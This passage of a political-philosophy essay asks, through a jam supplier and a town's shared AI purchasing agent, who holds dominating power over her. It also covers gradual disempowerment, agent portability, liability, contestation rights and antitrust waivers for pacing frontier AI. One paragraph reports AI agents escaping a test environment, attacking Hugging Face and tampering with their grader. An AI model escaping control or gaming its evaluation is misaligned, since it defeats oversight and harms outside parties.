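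### One buyer for sixty shops

Suppose a jam maker sells 500 jars a year to each of the 60 shops in a town. She earns €1.50 a jar, or €45,000 a year in all. If one shopkeeper dislikes her and stops buying, she loses €750. Then all the shops hand their purchasing over to the same AI agent, which compares offers, places orders and can drop any supplier. If it drops her, she loses the whole €45,000 and can earn only €15,000 at markets in other towns, so her exit cost is now €30,000. This is true even though the shops still compete and have made no agreement with one another. Like Adam Smith's tradesman, she used to have many customers, but now a single decision can take nearly all of them away.

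Most of Pettit's conditions are easy to apply. Dropping the jam supplier would make her choices worse, and the power to do it is ready for use. If the shops can get equally good jam elsewhere and nobody has to give her a reason, whoever drops her can do so with impunity. If no rule limits the grounds for dropping a supplier, she can be dropped at will. The power also affects some of her choices, such as whether to sell directly to shoppers or complain in the local paper about the agent. It is harder to say who has this power.

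The most obvious candidate for dominating the jam maker is the company that developed the agent. If the company can change the agent's instructions overnight, for example to favour suppliers who pay it a commission, it dominates the jam maker even if it never makes such a change. A landlord who evicts tenants through a bailiff has the same kind of power. On the view in *Group Agency*, the company itself could be the master, while Moen would look for the people who control it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Seth Lazar, predicts that most early successful agents will be "platform agents", which are controlled by platform companies and follow their business logic.

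But developers do not always control their systems. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nobody had asked them to do this, so it would be odd to say that OpenAI was exercising its will through them, though the company was still responsible for how it tested them.

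On a second reading, the purchasing agent itself dominates the jam maker. It meets List's conditions, since it tracks prices and stock, aims at cheap and reliable supplies, and places orders. Whether it can act "at will" depends more on how it works. A program that drops every supplier who delivers late three times has no discretion. An agent that weighs emails, reputations and forecasts, and revises its plans as it goes, is more like a human buyer. Suppliers might discover that it favours people who write to it in a certain tone, and start to flatter it. Sparks and Jayaram's remark that nobody needs to flatter a machine would then no longer hold. They concede that their claim about resentment would be false of a very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but in 2022 they thought this a remote possibility.

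The third reading is that no agent dominates the jam maker. Perhaps the developer cannot foresee what the software will do, and the software has nothing that counts as a will. On Pettit's definition, she is then merely unlucky, like a baker when the price of flour goes up. Those who believe in structural domination would disagree. Even without their theory, the comparison with flour is incomplete, because the shopkeepers chose to install the software and may be able to turn it off. If together they could restore her orders but need not listen to her, they have power over her that none of them had alone.

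The first reading fits best as long as the developer can change or stop the agent. The second becomes more plausible as the agent gains discretion and people lose the ability to correct it. The third applies only if the system has no will and people cannot control it. That situation is probably rarer than companies will claim when something goes wrong.

### The kindly machine

Suppose the agent treats every supplier well. It pays promptly, takes no commissions and drops nobody without good reason, but neither the shops nor the developer can overrule it. If the agent has a will, republicans have to say that the suppliers are in the same position as the slaves of a kindly master. If it has no will, Pettit cannot call this domination, even though the townspeople have lost control over how their shops buy goods.

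The natural reply is that good treatment is what matters. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would ask how likely the agent is to interfere with anyone. A human master can change his mind, or die and leave his slaves to a crueller heir, but a machine might be much more consistent. If the jam maker could be sure that the agent would never punish her for criticising it, she could speak freely. She might also prefer dealing with it to dealing with 60 shopkeepers who buy from their friends.

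This reply is more convincing for a machine than for a slave-owner, but it assumes that people can know the machine will go on treating them well. List points out that engineers can check fixed moral rules more easily than they can check a system that learned from examples, yet nobody knows how to write all of morality down as rules. People also change their minds about what good treatment is. The town might decide to buy more from local farms, or to pay more for goods with less packaging, and would have no way to make the agent comply. Even someone who cares only about results should therefore want a way to correct the agent. The two sides would still disagree only about a perfect agent that never needed correcting, because a republican would object that people have no say.

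People could also lose the ability to correct such systems without any machine or company taking it from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human labour, firms and officials need ordinary people less. Competition pushes each of them to hand over more decisions to AI, and those who gain wealth from this can use it to influence laws and culture. In Robert Hale's account of the factory, a worker could bargain by threatening to leave because the owner would lose money without him. If a machine can do his job just as cheaply, he loses that bargaining power.

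Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how much control people have already lost. Their argument also depends on AI eventually doing most human work, and on voters failing to use their votes to regulate or tax AI before they lose influence. But they identify a danger that someone looking for a single dominating agent could miss.

### Protecting the shops and protecting the jam maker

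Shopkeepers are much safer from the developer of their purchasing agent if they can easily switch to another agent. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, describes a free program that keeps a user's preferences and connections on her own computer. She can replace the AI model behind it with a one-line command, without starting again.

Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, expects most people to have less choice. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, and co-wrote its November 2026 report on AI agents, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. He argues that an agent that knows a person's tastes and works through her bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google, Meta and Microsoft also bundle their agents with products people already use. He admits that agents compete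 fiercely at present, so the monopoly he describes is a prediction. A white paper from ICLE, a research centre usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, emphasises how intense this rivalry is and how new companies spread their assistants across many platforms.

Established platforms can also keep rival agents out. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping assistant, and JPMorgan Chase has said it will stop outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, as The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports. Some of these companies may have good security reasons for doing so. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill that would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to admit the agents their users choose. These agents would also owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, as Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray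 into Agentic AI Regulation*.

Such a law would help the shops more than the jam maker, because she does not choose the agent. Hamilton makes a similar point about people who delete their social media accounts but still live under laws that the platforms helped to shape. A loyal agent might bargain harder with her, since its duty would be to the shops. Competition between agents would help her if the shops used different ones. If four agents each bought for 15 shops, losing one would cost her at most €11,250. But if all four used the same underlying model, they might reject her for the same reason.

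Liability rules address a different problem, which is who bears responsibility when an AI system causes harm. List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility itself or someone else takes responsibility for it. The system would have to be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information it needs, and control what it does. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

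Strict liability would stop companies from blaming the software, without requiring anyone to decide whether the software has a will. But it compensates people only for harms that the law recognises, and a buyer who drops a supplier usually breaks no law. It also does nothing about power that nobody has used.

The jam maker would gain more from a right to contest the decision. She would need to know why the agent dropped her and be able to appeal to someone who could restore her orders. This works on all three readings, provided someone can overrule the agent. Sparks and Jayaram would let another automated system hear the appeal, but one running on the same model might repeat the mistake. A human reviewer brings back human discretion, so the reviewer must also follow public rules and answer to someone.

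### May rivals agree to slow down?

Competition between AI companies protects their customers, but it can also push the companies to build systems faster than they learn to control them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

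Without a waiver, American courts might treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight find that existing law offers only partial protection. Yet officials from both parties were sceptical of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that combining regulation with a waiver "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety was already legal.

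Kanter's answer works for laboratories that want to warn each other about security flaws, but it is less convincing for an agreement to slow development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, makes a similar distinction in European law between common safety standards and agreements that limit output or protect incumbents.

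David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. He argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need neither permission nor a "cartel" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post). It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic would benefit from rules that only rich, established firms could afford to follow. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Anthropic was also preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than two trillion dollars.

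But Sacks's advice doesn't account for the problem the Staffordshire potters described in 1863, when they said competition kept them from voluntarily shortening children's hours. A company can sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the July attack. But a long pause would hurt a company far more if its rivals carried on, and two companies that both want to slow down may each be afraid to go first.

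But the potters asked for a law that would bind them all, not for permission to make an agreement among themselves. Franz Böhm would have cared about that difference because he objected to cartels. Amodei also wrote that regulating all the leading American companies would be the most effective way to pace development.

Limiting private power and making AI safer conflict most sharply if the government will not pass such a law. A private agreement would let a few companies decide how fast to develop a technology that affects everyone, and they could use the agreement to keep newcomers out. Without an agreement, their race would expose the public to dangers it has not accepted and cannot control. A narrow waiver would be easier to defend than a general one if officials had to approve and publish each limit, newcomers could object, and the waiver soon expired. Even a narrow waiver would give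 the companies a strong reason to lobby those officials, which is why Böhm opposed letting a state authority exempt cartels from the German ban.
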